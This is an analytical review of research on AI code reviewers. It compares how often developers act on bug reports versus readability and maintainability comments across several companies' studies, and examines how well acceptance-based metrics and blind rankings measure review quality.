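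Tone may be starting to matter less. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed since AI began helping to write code, 31% agreed that authors now take comments less personally, and 12% disagreed. Authors may take comments less personally because they feel less ownership of code that an AI wrote. In interviews, reviewers said they felt freer to nitpick or skip softening phrases because authors often deal with comments through an agent. But raters who compare critiques for training still read them themselves, and may keep preferring a pleasant tone even if developers care less about it.

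### What developers want from an AI reviewer

Developers may not want the same things from an AI reviewer as from a colleague. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their own reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI could deal with low-level problems, leaving people free to look at the rest. Half of respondents also said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed. Knowledge sharing, a criterion for a quarter of OpenDev's respondents, may therefore matter less now than the older surveys suggest.

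*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) draws on surveys and interviews with 50 experienced reviewers in the core infrastructure teams of a large technology company. They consistently named catching critical bugs as the top priority for an automated reviewer. They also wanted few nitpicks, few invented bugs, and comments attached to the correct lines. One view was that "even one false positive can erode trust", and early feedback from a team using the paper's tool confirmed that developers were especially sensitive to false alarms.

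The researchers were building a tool to find defects, and bugs are a bigger risk for infrastructure teams than for most, so other developers might state these priorities less firmly. Still, this is a very clear statement that developers want an AI reviewer to find real bugs.

*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a survey in which eight expert developers at Ericsson, the telecoms company, commented on a model's reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. They liked suggestions for more meaningful variable names. They objected to reviews that were irrelevant, too wordy or wrong, for instance about the types of variables.

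This evidence is thin, since it comes from eight people with no counts of who said what. The reviews may also have contained few reports of real bugs to praise, because the prompt asked only for things to improve, in under 50 words. But the evidence fits the OpenDev ratings, where naming scored 3.11 as a comment type and 3.75 in ratings of real comments. Readers can see at once whether a suggested name is better, but they have to work out whether a reported bug exists before they can properly credit the report.

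## Which AI review comments developers act on

Developers at Meta apparently act on an AI reviewer's bug reports more often than on its advice about names, as one would expect if they value the bug reports more. At Atlassian, and in open-source projects that use the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, developers act on both kinds of comment about equally often.

### What counts as acting on a comment

Published acceptance rates run from under 1% to over 70%, partly because researchers count different things. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge whether later edits to a file addressed at least one specific point in a comment. By that test, developers addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of the comments from four AI tools, and 60% of those from human reviewers in the same projects. Developers addressed a larger share of comments from tools that commented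 on particular lines than from tools that commented on whole files.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted a comment as resolved when someone on the project marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub. Resolution rates were 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex, 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a thread and repairing a problem.

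Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparing types of comment within one study is safer, because the definition stays the same. Comparing tools is risky even within a study. Copilot had the highest resolution rate but the smallest share of functional defects among its resolved comments, at 18.1% compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. But the tools differ in many other ways, and Cynthia and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of resolution was a ready-made code change in the comment. They don't give a resolution rate for each type of comment.

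### Atlassian: a later commit changed the line

Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) report how often developers resolved each type of comment in *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* They randomly sampled 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer wrote on internal projects at the software company Atlassian in June and July 2025. A comment counted as resolved if a later commit (a saved set of edits) changed the line it was attached to. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the comments by type.

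Developers resolved 43.3% of comments about readability (586 of 1,354), 41.9% of those about bugs (399 of 952), 36.2% of those about maintainability (483 of 1,333) and 28.6% of those about design.

Readability comes first, but its lead over bugs could easily be chance. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of comments. For readability and bugs, this comes to 2.1 percentage points, and the gap is only 1.4. The data fit anything from a lead of about 5.5 points for readability to a lead of 2.7 points for bugs.

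The resolution rate for bug comments was 5.7 points higher than for maintainability comments. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Atlassian's "maintainability" category includes security and performance as well as documentation and hard-coded values, and a security hole is closer to a bug than to an unclear name. Readability and maintainability comments together had a resolution rate of 39.8%. Adding design comments, of which there were at most 361, would lower that to about 38.5%. By this estimate, the rate for bug comments was two to three points higher than for all other comments combined.

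The true gap may be larger, because GPT-4.1 sorted the comments poorly. Two people who labelled 100 comments agreed closely (kappa 0.80 and 0.86 in two rounds), but GPT-4.1 agreed only moderately with their final labels (0.42). Sorting errors usually make the measured rates for two types closer than the true rates. Suppose developers act on 50% of bug comments and 40% of readability comments, but a quarter of the comments labelled as each type are actually the other. The measured rates would be 47.5% and 42.5%, half the true gap. So the Atlassian figures don't rule out a moderate preference for bug reports, or for readability advice.

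### CodeRabbit: the developer's reply

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used developers' replies to judge whether they accepted AI review comments. They collected comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, from 239 open-source projects over its first two years, and kept the 31,073 that had received a reply. Based on the replies, GPT-5.1 labelled 36.4% of these comments as accepted and 56.3% as rejected. In the remaining 7.3%, the developer had brought a colleague into the discussion.

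The 56.3% is not the rate at which developers reject CodeRabbit's comments in general, because it counts only replies, which cover about 9% of the 332,693 comments collected. The sample leaves out developers who fixed a bug or ignored a comment without replying, and those who disagree have more reason to reply. GPT-5.1 was also instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it agreed to act or called on a colleague, even if it only asked the tool a question. Lin and colleagues chose replies partly because they capture promises to fix something later, which a search for changed lines would miss.

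The comparison between comment types is more reliable, provided developers are about equally selective in replying to each type. Three-quarters of the comments were about how the code functions, and the rest were about maintainability. Developers accepted 36.5% of the functional comments and 35.8% of the maintainability comments, and rejected 56.2% and 56.7%, respectively. Even with this many comments, both differences could be due to chance.

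Their reasons differed, though. The table gives each outcome as a share of all comments of that type.

| Outcome | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Discussed with a colleague | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected as a poor fit with the developer's aims or habits | 21.1% | 31.6% |

Most of the "invalid" comments reported problems that did not exist, and the others were redundant or outside the purpose of the change. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that code for loading pages of results could loop forever. The developer answered that the server decides whether there is a next page, so the loop would end. In a typical comment outside the purpose of the change, it recommended error handling for a function, and the developer replied that the prototype wasn't meant to have any yet.

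Excluding the comments they called invalid, developers accepted 56% of functional comments and 48% of maintainability comments. This suggests that developers favour bug reports when they believe them, and that CodeRabbit's invented bugs cancel this advantage. However, part of the difference may come from the labels. Developers can label a false bug report invalid, but unwanted advice to restructure a function usually isn't false, so more of the unwanted maintainability comments stay in the calculation.

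Dividing the comments into finer categories reveals little more. Developers accepted 40.4% of comments about logical errors, such as the one in `page_count`, and 39.9% of those about documentation. They accepted 60% of comments about naming and 87.5% of those about testing, which Lin and colleagues treat as a possible opportunity for the tool, but there were only five naming comments and eight testing comments.

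Over the two years, the share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, while the share of comments about how the code functions rose by 0.7 points a month. A tool can evidently write more about bugs without lowering its acceptance rate, at least while the model behind it is improving.

### Predicting which comments developers will reject

Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict rejection, so that a tool could hold back comments developers wouldn't want. This filter resembles a reward model, since it learns from people's reactions and scores new comments. They trained the models on the 30,776 comments that GPT-5.1 had labelled and tested them on 297 that people had labelled.

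The best model had a precision of 68%, meaning that developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. Its recall was 87%, meaning that it flagged 87% of those they had rejected. The usual summary of the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.76. Lin and colleagues call this a viable filter, but the score is less impressive than it looks. At the overall rejection rate of 56.3%, a program that flagged every comment would have a precision of 56.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.72.

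Suppose the best model screens 1,000 comments, of which developers would reject 563. It would filter out about 490 of those, but also about 230 of the 437 that developers would accept or discuss. The remaining comments would be much better on average, but more than half of the welcome ones would be gone, possibly including reports of serious bugs.

The model also did nearly as well when given only the text of the comment, without the code, reaching a precision of 66%, a recall of 83% and an F1 of about 0.74. Nobody can check whether a bug exists from the comment alone, so the model must have learned mostly how rejected comments tend to read or what they tend to be about.

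### Suggestions that developers merged

A stricter test is whether developers use the code that a reviewer proposes. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people across 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change remained in the merged version.

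Developers adopted 16.7% of the AI suggestions that fixed defects and 16.8% of those that improved the code in other ways. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the similar rates here than at Atlassian, because the model that labelled the comments agreed closely with a person who checked 383 of them (kappa 0.85).

Developers adopted 59.2% of human reviewers' suggestions for improvement but only 53.7% of their suggestions about defects. Distrust of AI can't explain this gap, which is larger than chance would normally produce, though the sample included only 616 suggestions about defects.

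How adoption is measured may explain some of this. There is usually one obvious way to carry out a suggested renaming, but there can be several ways to fix a bug. For example, the function `page_count` can be fixed by returning `(n_items + page_size - 1) // page_size` or by calling `math.ceil`, which rounds up, on the quotient. If the reviewer suggests the first fix and the developer agrees there is a bug but writes the second, the suggestion might not count as adopted.

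Developers often fix a problem that an AI reviewer raises without adopting its suggestion. Zhong and colleagues read 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way. In a further 11.2%, the developer said it was fixed, but the researchers could not find a matching commit. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7%. The researchers don't break these reasons down by type of suggestion, so it is unclear how far bug reports would move ahead of other types if alternative fixes counted as adoption.

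### Meta: what the accepted comments were about

Meta's figures suggest the opposite. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label three sets of comments by theme. The first was 2,000 human comments, chosen at random from 18,000 that had each been addressed by a code change. The second was 2,000 comments chosen at random from those by Meta's AI reviewer, whatever their outcome. The third was 712 AI comments that engineers had reacted to positively, replied to and addressed.

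The last column below divides a theme's share of the accepted AI comments by its share of all the AI comments.

| Theme | Human | AI, all | AI, accepted | Accepted ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% | 1.8 |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% | 10 |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 3.0 |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% | 0.83 |
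| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% | 0.20 |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% | 0.11 |

This accepted-to-generated ratio compares a theme's acceptance rate with the average. If the tool writes 1,000 comments and engineers accept 100, about 255 of the comments written and 46 of those accepted concern correctness. Engineers therefore accept 18% of correctness comments, which is 1.8 times the 10% average. They accept three or four of the 308 comments on best practices, or about 1%.

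In the same example, the tool writes 20 comments about security, and 20 of the accepted comments concern security, so engineers would have to accept every security comment. That is hard to believe of any tool. Either far fewer than a tenth of Meta's AI comments met the conditions for acceptance, or the 712 came from a different mix of comments than the 2,000 did. Maddila and colleagues don't report the overall acceptance rate, and they filtered the two samples separately, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It is least reliable for security, because 2.0% of 2,000 is only about 40 comments.

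The labels add more uncertainty, because Maddila and colleagues don't report checking how well the model's labels agreed with people's. The model could give a comment several themes, yet each column adds up to about 100%, so the percentages are presumably shares of labels, not of comments.

The conditions for acceptance may matter most. A developer can apply a style suggestion without responding to it, while a developer who avoids a serious bug because of the tool is more likely to leave a thumbs-up and a reply. Requiring both a fix and this kind of feedback would raise the share of bugs among accepted comments even if developers fixed everything equally often. This could explain some of the ratio of 1.8 for correctness, but the effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference between 1.8 and 0.11.

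Maddila and colleagues found a similar mix of themes in successful AI and human comments. They also say that engineers act on AI comments about correctness, security and code quality at rates comparable to those for human comments, but their data can't show this. The mix could be similar even if engineers acted on half of the human comments and a twentieth of the AI ones.

### Why Meta's human reviewers seem to write so much about bugs

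Correctness accounts for 44.4% of the human comments at Meta, whereas bugs made up a quarter or less in most older counts. One reason is that Maddila and colleagues kept only comments that led to a code change, which excludes questions, praise and advice that the author turned down. That can't be the whole reason, because Beller and colleagues also counted changes and found that only 19–31% concerned bugs.

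The categories also differ. Meta's correctness theme includes bug prevention and input checks as well as actual faults, so it probably covers advice to guard against a failure that may never occur. A comment can have several labels, so one that is mainly about structure can also count toward correctness.

What an AI reviewer comments on depends heavily on its instructions and model, so the gap between human and AI comments at Meta doesn't hold for all AI reviewers either. At Atlassian, Goldman and colleagues had an AI reviewer comment on 300 changes that people had already reviewed. Of its comments, 18.2% were about bugs, compared with 6.5% of the human comments. CodeRabbit's comments were mostly about function.

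Meta used the findings to build a new reviewer, Spotlight, which prioritizes correctness, security and performance and flags only a few places in each change. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. Spotlight identified 9.7% of the known problems, compared with 3.3% for the older reviewer. Knowing which subjects engineers care about helps a tool choose what to look for, but Spotlight still missed about nine in ten of the known problems.

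### An earlier trial at Mozilla and Ubisoft

In one trial, reviewers accepted AI-drafted comments about bugs much less often than other advice. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft a tool that drafted comments with GPT-4o, a model now long out of date. The reviewers decided which drafts to publish, so acceptance reflects their judgment rather than that of the code's author.

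Reviewers published 8.1% of the AI-drafted comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. The rates were 4.8% and 5.2% for functional comments, and 18.2% and 18.6% for refactoring comments. A model sorted the comments into these categories, and its labels matched human labels only moderately (kappa 0.45), but random sorting errors would tend to shrink a gap this large rather than create it.

The comparison was slightly unfair to functional comments. The researchers had told the tool to look for bugs and serious readability problems and to drop several kinds of minor advice. About four-fifths of its drafts were functional, so it may have included many doubtful bug reports while keeping only its better suggestions about structure. At Ubisoft, reviewers spent a median of 16 seconds on drafts they didn't publish, which is long enough to see whether a simpler structure would help but often too short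 to establish whether a reported bug is real.

Reviewers could also mark an unpublished draft as a useful tip for themselves or for the developer. Including these tips, reviewers at Mozilla found value in 19.0% of functional drafts and 36.4% of refactoring drafts. At Ubisoft, they found value in 29.0% of functional drafts and 25.0% of refactoring drafts, though that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers apparently found some reports of possible bugs worth a second look even when they wouldn't send them to a colleague.

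### Whether bug comments earn a premium

Dividing the acceptance rate for bug comments by the rate for maintainability comments puts all these studies on one scale. A result above 1 means that developers accept bug comments at a higher rate. Meta's overall acceptance rate is unknown, but it cancels out when one theme's ratio is divided by another's. This calculation treats correctness as the bug category and combines code quality, design and best practices as maintainability.

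| Study | A comment counts as accepted when | Bug rate ÷ maintainability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maddila and colleagues, Meta | an engineer reacts positively, replies and addresses it | 4.9 |
| Goldman and colleagues, Atlassian | a later commit changes the line | about 1.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit | the developer's reply accepts it | 1.02 |
| Zhong and colleagues, AI suggestions | the merged code resembles the suggestion | 0.99 |
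| Zhong and colleagues, human suggestions | the merged code resembles the suggestion | 0.91 |
| Olewicki and colleagues, Mozilla and Ubisoft | a reviewer publishes it | 0.26 and 0.28 |

Engineers at Meta clearly favored bug reports over other comments, though the size of that preference is uncertain. The preference is slight at best at Atlassian and absent from the CodeRabbit replies. These differences partly reflect the other kinds of comments each tool made. Almost a third of the comments from Meta's reviewer were about best practices, and engineers hardly ever accepted those, so comments about correctness did well by comparison. Atlassian's tool also gave readability advice, which developers acted on more than 40% of the time.

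Developers probably get more from a correct bug report than from a readability comment. They accept the two kinds about equally often, even though bug reports take more effort and CodeRabbit's were more often wrong. But an acceptance rate counts every accepted comment equally. At Atlassian's rates, a reviewer that commented only on readability would score 43.3%, and one that commented only on bugs would score 41.9%.

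## What it shows when a comment is acted on

Researchers often call a comment useful if a developer acted on it. The idea goes back to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), which used it as a shortcut for sorting more comments than anyone could read. Later work treated it as the definition of a useful comment, and at least one company now uses it to decide what its review tool should comment on.

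### From interviews to an automatic label

Bosu and colleagues first asked seven developers at Microsoft to rate 145 comments on their own recent code. The developers called almost 69% of them useful or somewhat useful, including most reports of functional defects. Some called nitpicks about typos, names and indentation useful, while others called them only somewhat useful. After discussing this with the developers, the researchers counted nitpicks as useful, partly because such comments often led to changes in the code, so a comment about a typo could get the same label as one about a logical error.

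The interviews also suggested a signal that a computer could detect. Authors often changed the code close to a useful comment, so the researchers called such comments "change triggers". They sorted another 844 comments by hand and tried distances of up to ten lines between comment and change. One line worked best. Of the comments followed by a change within one line, 88% were useful, and the test identified 78% of all the useful comments.

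These figures somewhat overstate how well the signal predicts usefulness. When an author had not replied to a comment, Bosu and colleagues checked later versions of the code to help decide whether the comment was useful, so the change helped produce the label it was supposed to predict. A better check came from five developers who judged 125 comments they had received. By then the researchers had combined the signal with others, such as whether someone had marked the thread "Resolved" or "Won't Fix". Their classifier labelled as useful 91 of the 97 comments that the developers called useful, but also 14 of the 28 that they called not useful. That may be accurate enough for comparing large groups of comments, which was the classifier's purpose, but it is a weak basis for judging a single comment.

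*Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) traces how the definition spread. A 2018 study of Google's Chromium project relied on the "Done" button that code authors click after dealing with a comment. Turzo and Bosu also counted an author's acknowledgement or promise to act later. A missing click was weak evidence that the author had not acted. The Chromium researchers read 2,047 comments that their automatic method had marked as not acted on and kept only 800 as correctly labelled.

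Developers rarely say what they think of a comment, so researchers look for changes to the code instead. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes a Google tool that checks code against the company's best practices. Developers clicked a feedback button on about 10% of its comments in the review system, but later edits resolved an estimated 40%.

*Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2017) applied the Microsoft test to 1,116 comments at one company. A comment counted as useful if it triggered a change within ten lines, a looser limit than the one that had worked best at Microsoft. By this test, 498 comments (44.47%) were not useful. Some of those may have been good advice, because changes farther away did not count. If a developer read critique A and corrected the page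 count in the distant code that calls `page_count`, A would be classed as "non-useful".

Useful comments shared more vocabulary with the changed code. On a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same mix of words, the median similarity was 0.24 for useful comments and 0.17 for the rest. A comment that names things in the code is probably more specific, but it doesn't have to be about a bug. Both critiques of `page_count` mention `n_items`.

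The wording of a comment did little to predict whether it was labelled useful. A model that used only features of the text was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for calling every comment useful. The reviewer's experience was a better predictor, at 65.4%. On 366 new comments, the full model of Rahman and colleagues was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.6% for calling them all useful.

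Later classifiers predict the label better, still without access to the code. Ahmed and Eisty (2025), in *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, trained them on the text of comments from three projects or companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a simple model based on word counts did best. Without the code, neither could check whether a reported bug existed.

### A renamed variable and a repaired crash

A change-based label is 1 if the code near the comment changes and 0 if it doesn't. Renaming a variable and fixing a crash both get a 1, because the label doesn't measure what would have happened if the developer had left the code alone.

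The invented times from the `page_count` example show how much this can matter. A bug that gets past review wastes an hour, a better name saves five minutes, and checking any comment takes five minutes. Suppose one reviewer suggests ten names and developers adopt eight. Its acceptance rate is 80%, but the new names save 40 minutes and checking all ten suggestions takes 50. Another reviewer reports ten bugs, and five are real and get fixed. Its acceptance rate is 50%, but it saves 250 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking, minus any damage the false alarms do.

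Weighting each accepted comment by its value would require someone to estimate that value. A changed line is an appealing measure because a program can detect it without human judgment.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, manages its AI reviewer using the "outdated rate", which *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of comments seen by developers that are followed by a change to the flagged lines. The rate was 31.5% for spelling errors, 18.9% for errors in algorithms or business logic, and 11.5% for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. That last figure is probably based on only about 26 comments, so it is weak evidence that developers neglect security. The gap between spelling and logic is much too large to be chance. It could mean that the tool's comments about logic were more often wrong, or that developers found spelling easier to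 fix, but the rate can't show which.

### Length, location and ready-made code

If a comment's form affects whether developers act on it, a critic could raise its acceptance rate without finding anything new. The study of AI reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks, gives the most detail on this. Its models first judged whether a comment was "valid", meaning that it made a specific point someone could act on, and then checked for later edits. On 150 comments that people had labelled, the models distinguished addressed comments from the rest with 91.5% accuracy.

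In this study, developers addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from each AI tool. The paper's discussion calls these shares of valid comments, but its table counts every comment, including vague ones and ones with no suggestion. Among valid comments with a clear outcome, developers addressed about 79% of the human ones and 9.2% of the AI ones, so vagueness explains little of the gap.

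Sun and colleagues found that developers acted more often on comments made up largely of code. They addressed 4.2% of valid AI comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were more than about half code. For human comments, the figures were 71.2% and 89.9%. Part of the difference is that a developer can copy a suggested fix in seconds. But a reviewer who can write the fix has usually understood the problem, so comments with code may also be sounder.

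Length is more clearly a matter of form, but the evidence that it matters here is weak. Sun and colleagues report that developers favoured concise comments, but the correlation was only −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 they had set as the minimum for a meaningful one. Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers acted less on long and complex comments, so the effect is probably real. A subtle bug can take longer to explain than a bad name, and a preference for short comments would then put the comment about the bug at a disadvantage.

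Location is harder to classify, because a precise location saves the reader a search but also forces the reviewer to make a claim about something in particular. Developers addressed 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from the tools that commented on particular lines, and 0.9% to 4.2% from those that commented on whole files. The tools also differed in other ways, including their instructions to the model. The most successful tool had more than 400 words of instructions, which included avoiding generalities, while the most widely used one had instructions to write a brief review in a sentence or two.

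The clearest sign that a comment's substance matters comes from one tool that ran on two OpenAI models, both now obsolete. Developers addressed 5.5% of its valid comments when it used GPT-3.5 and 16.4% when it used GPT-4. Since the tool was the same, GPT-4 probably made better points, although it may also have written them more clearly.

Whether a comment is acted on also varies with the developer's experience. Developers with at most 124 earlier commits to a project addressed about 16% of valid AI comments, while the most experienced group addressed 3.3%. Experienced developers may be better at spotting bad advice, or less willing to take advice from a tool. All these results are associations, so the study can't show how the same developer would have reacted to the same point in a different form.

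An accepted comment may also have started out wrong. In one case, a tool suggested testing that thinning out a dataset left its start and end times exactly the same. A senior developer objected that rounding would make the test fail. The tool then suggested allowing a small difference, and the developer adopted that version. If a label records only the final change, the tool gets full credit, even though the developer found the flaw in its first suggestion.

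### When the line changes and the problem stays

Developers may act on a comment about something trivial, as discussed above, but they may also change a line without responding to the comment at all. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, a position paper by Mamdouh Alenezi, illustrates this with a function called `parse_quantity`, which should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The table covers four later revisions of the code and compares two ways of deciding whether the problem is gone. One treats the comment as resolved once the commented line has changed, and the other reruns the reviewer's example.

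| Revision | What the developer does | Has the line changed? | Does the code reject −3? | Is the problem gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | Submits the original code | No | No | No |
| r1 | Reformats the line | Yes | No | No |
| r2 | Adds a check that rejects negative numbers but accepts zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| r3 | Moves the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
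| r4 | Edits the helper, which now accepts zero again | Yes | Yes | No |

The changed-line test registers a success at r1, when the developer has only changed the layout. The reviewer's example is better evidence, but it doesn't reveal the problem with zero at r2 or r4. At r4, the developer doesn't change the function that the reviewer commented on.

Alenezi then built 441 histories like this one from 12 small Python programs. At every revision, he ran all of the program's six or seven hidden checks to see whether the problem was still there. It remained in 631 of the 1,284 revisions he assessed after the original comments. A rule that marked a comment as resolved once its line had changed, and never reopened it, wrongly treated the problem as fixed in 460 of those 631 revisions (72.9%).

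Of the 460 errors, purely cosmetic edits account for 194, partial repairs for about 119, and later edits that brought the problem back for about 147.

The rule also made the opposite error, though less often. In 41 revisions, the developer had fixed the problem by adding code around the commented line, which stayed as it was. Someone could repair `page_count` in the same way:

```python
def page_count(n_items, page_size):
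    """Return how many pages are needed to show n_items."""
    if n_items % page_size == 0:
        return n_items // page_size
    return n_items // page_size + 1
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder, so the new lines handle the case where the items exactly fill the last page. A reviewer who attached the bug report to the final line would get no credit under this rule.

The 72.9% figure shows how the measure can fail but not how often it fails in real projects, because Alenezi wrote the programs and chose the mix of edits. Leaving out just the cosmetic edits would lower the figure to about 61%. The rule is also a simplification, and he does not present it as a model of how GitHub or any review tool decides that a comment is resolved.

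Running tests reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Rerunning only the reviewer's example still wrongly cleared 37% of the revisions in which the problem remained, partly because Alenezi had designed the partial repairs to pass that example. Running three checks lowered that to 11%. What counted as fixed was also in some doubt. When he had an AI agent write a second set of checks from the review comments and the original code, the two sets disagreed about 92 of the 1,284 revisions.

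### Easy fixes and costly warnings

Even when a change is a genuine response, it mostly shows that the developer thought it worth the effort. As a rough model, a developer acts on a comment if

p × S > E

where p is how likely the developer thinks it is that the comment is right, S is the time the change would save if it is, and E is the time the change takes. A better name for `n_items` passes easily, since it saves five minutes for a few seconds of typing.

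Suppose a critic correctly warns of a bug that would waste ten hours, and the repair takes four. A developer who gives the warning a 30% chance of being right expects the repair to save only three hours, so they leave the code alone. They would make the repair if they were certain the bug was real. The warning was worth far more than a suggested name change, but if we judge critics by whether developers act on their comments, it counts as a failure and an accepted name change counts as a success.

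Some sign of this appears in the Microsoft interviews. Some comments pointed out work that was needed, but not in the current development cycle, and authors called them not useful if they saw no immediate action to take. Authors also occasionally marked a useful comment "Won't Fix" to postpone the work. Some of the CodeRabbit comments that Lin and colleagues classed as a poor fit with the developer's aims or habits may also have been correct.

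Developers seldom explain why they ignore a warning, so it is unknown how often they ignore a correct one. Cynthia and colleagues collected 15,652 unresolved AI comments, of which only 1,056 had received a reply. In the discussions they read, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose. Developers may have had other reasons for leaving the unanswered comments unresolved.

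ByteDance removes review rules whose comments are accurate but rarely lead to a change, because it considers such comments to have little practical value. This is a sensible way to get rid of pedantry, but it would also remove a rule that correctly warns of serious problems if the repairs took so long that developers kept putting them off.

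## Experiments in which developers judge AI reviews

In an experiment, researchers choose which reviews people see, so they can test things that records from working tools can't show. They can hide who wrote a review, or plant problems in the code and count how many a review finds. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) hid who wrote each review, and judges ranked an AI's reviews above the most popular human ones. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) planted problems in the code. Developers who were given an AI's review kept most of its points but found no more of the planted problems than developers working alone.

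### A blind ranking with no known bug

On Code Review Stack Exchange, people post code for review. Other users write reviews and vote on them, and the person who asked can mark one as the accepted answer. Heumüller and Ortmeier took 280 requests, each with its three top-voted human reviews, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write a fourth for each. Four judges, a mix of computer science students and professional developers, ranked the four reviews of every request without being told who wrote them.

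The judges put the AI's review first more often than in any other place, and on average they ranked it above even the accepted answers. The published p-values are very small (about 10⁻³⁶ for the comparison with accepted answers), but they overstate the certainty. The test treats every rank as independent, but placing one review first pushes the other three down, and the same four people produced all 1,120 rankings. The lead is probably real, but it is harder to say how large it would be with four different judges.

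Heumüller and Ortmeier point out that the judges' rankings of the human reviews agreed with those of the site's users. The judges preferred accepted answers to other answers, and top-voted answers to those with fewer votes. This shows that the judges weren't ranking at random and that they shared the users' tastes, but not that either group was rewarding correctness, since voters may like a well-written review too.

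Nobody established what was wrong with the code in the 280 requests, so the ranking can't show whether the AI won by finding bugs that three people had missed or by giving sensible advice in good English. McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, ran their blind comparisons on code with known bugs.

### Polish as a rival explanation

Heumüller and Ortmeier tried to keep style out of the ranking. They told the model to write at most 200 words and not to use a numbered list. They dropped every request in which any of the four reviews was longer than 1,000 characters, and they told the judges to consider only substance. They concede that the AI's grammar and structure were still polished enough for judges to guess which review it had written, and that the judges may have favoured fluent writing without realising it.

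The length limit also doesn't make reviews equally long, so an AI review of 900 characters could still be judged against a two-line human one. The limit also removed any request with a long answer among its top three, which probably excluded some of the most thorough human reviews.

They propose a better control for future work. An AI would rewrite the human reviews in the same polished style as its own, and the researchers would check that judges could no longer tell the two apart. Judges would then rank the reviews again. If the AI's lead disappeared, polish would explain it; otherwise, the judges must have found the AI's reviews better in substance.

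No published study appears to have run this control on code reviews, though the rewriting is feasible. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, a model rewrote human comments, and they came out sounding alike. That similarity is a drawback in training data, but this control requires it. A language model scored the rewritten comments, so the scores don't show whether developers preferred them to the originals.

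Rewriting can also change what a review claims. A model asked only to improve the wording of critique A might correct or remove its false claim about a crash, so the judges would see a better review than the human wrote. Researchers would have to compare the claims before and after rewriting. Even then, wording and substance can't be fully separated, because a bug report that nobody can follow is worth less than a clear one.

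### Changing the presentation on purpose

The clearest evidence that presentation alone can raise a rating comes from reviews of scientific papers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or pasting in the paper's abstract. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference each rated either the original or the padded version of one review, chosen at random.

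The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers also compared ratings of the two versions of the same review in pairs:

P(padded rated higher) + ½ × P(tie) = 0.64

This figure would be 0.5 if padding made no difference. Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. The raters were experts in the field, but they would make this mistake if they judged thoroughness by the amount of text.

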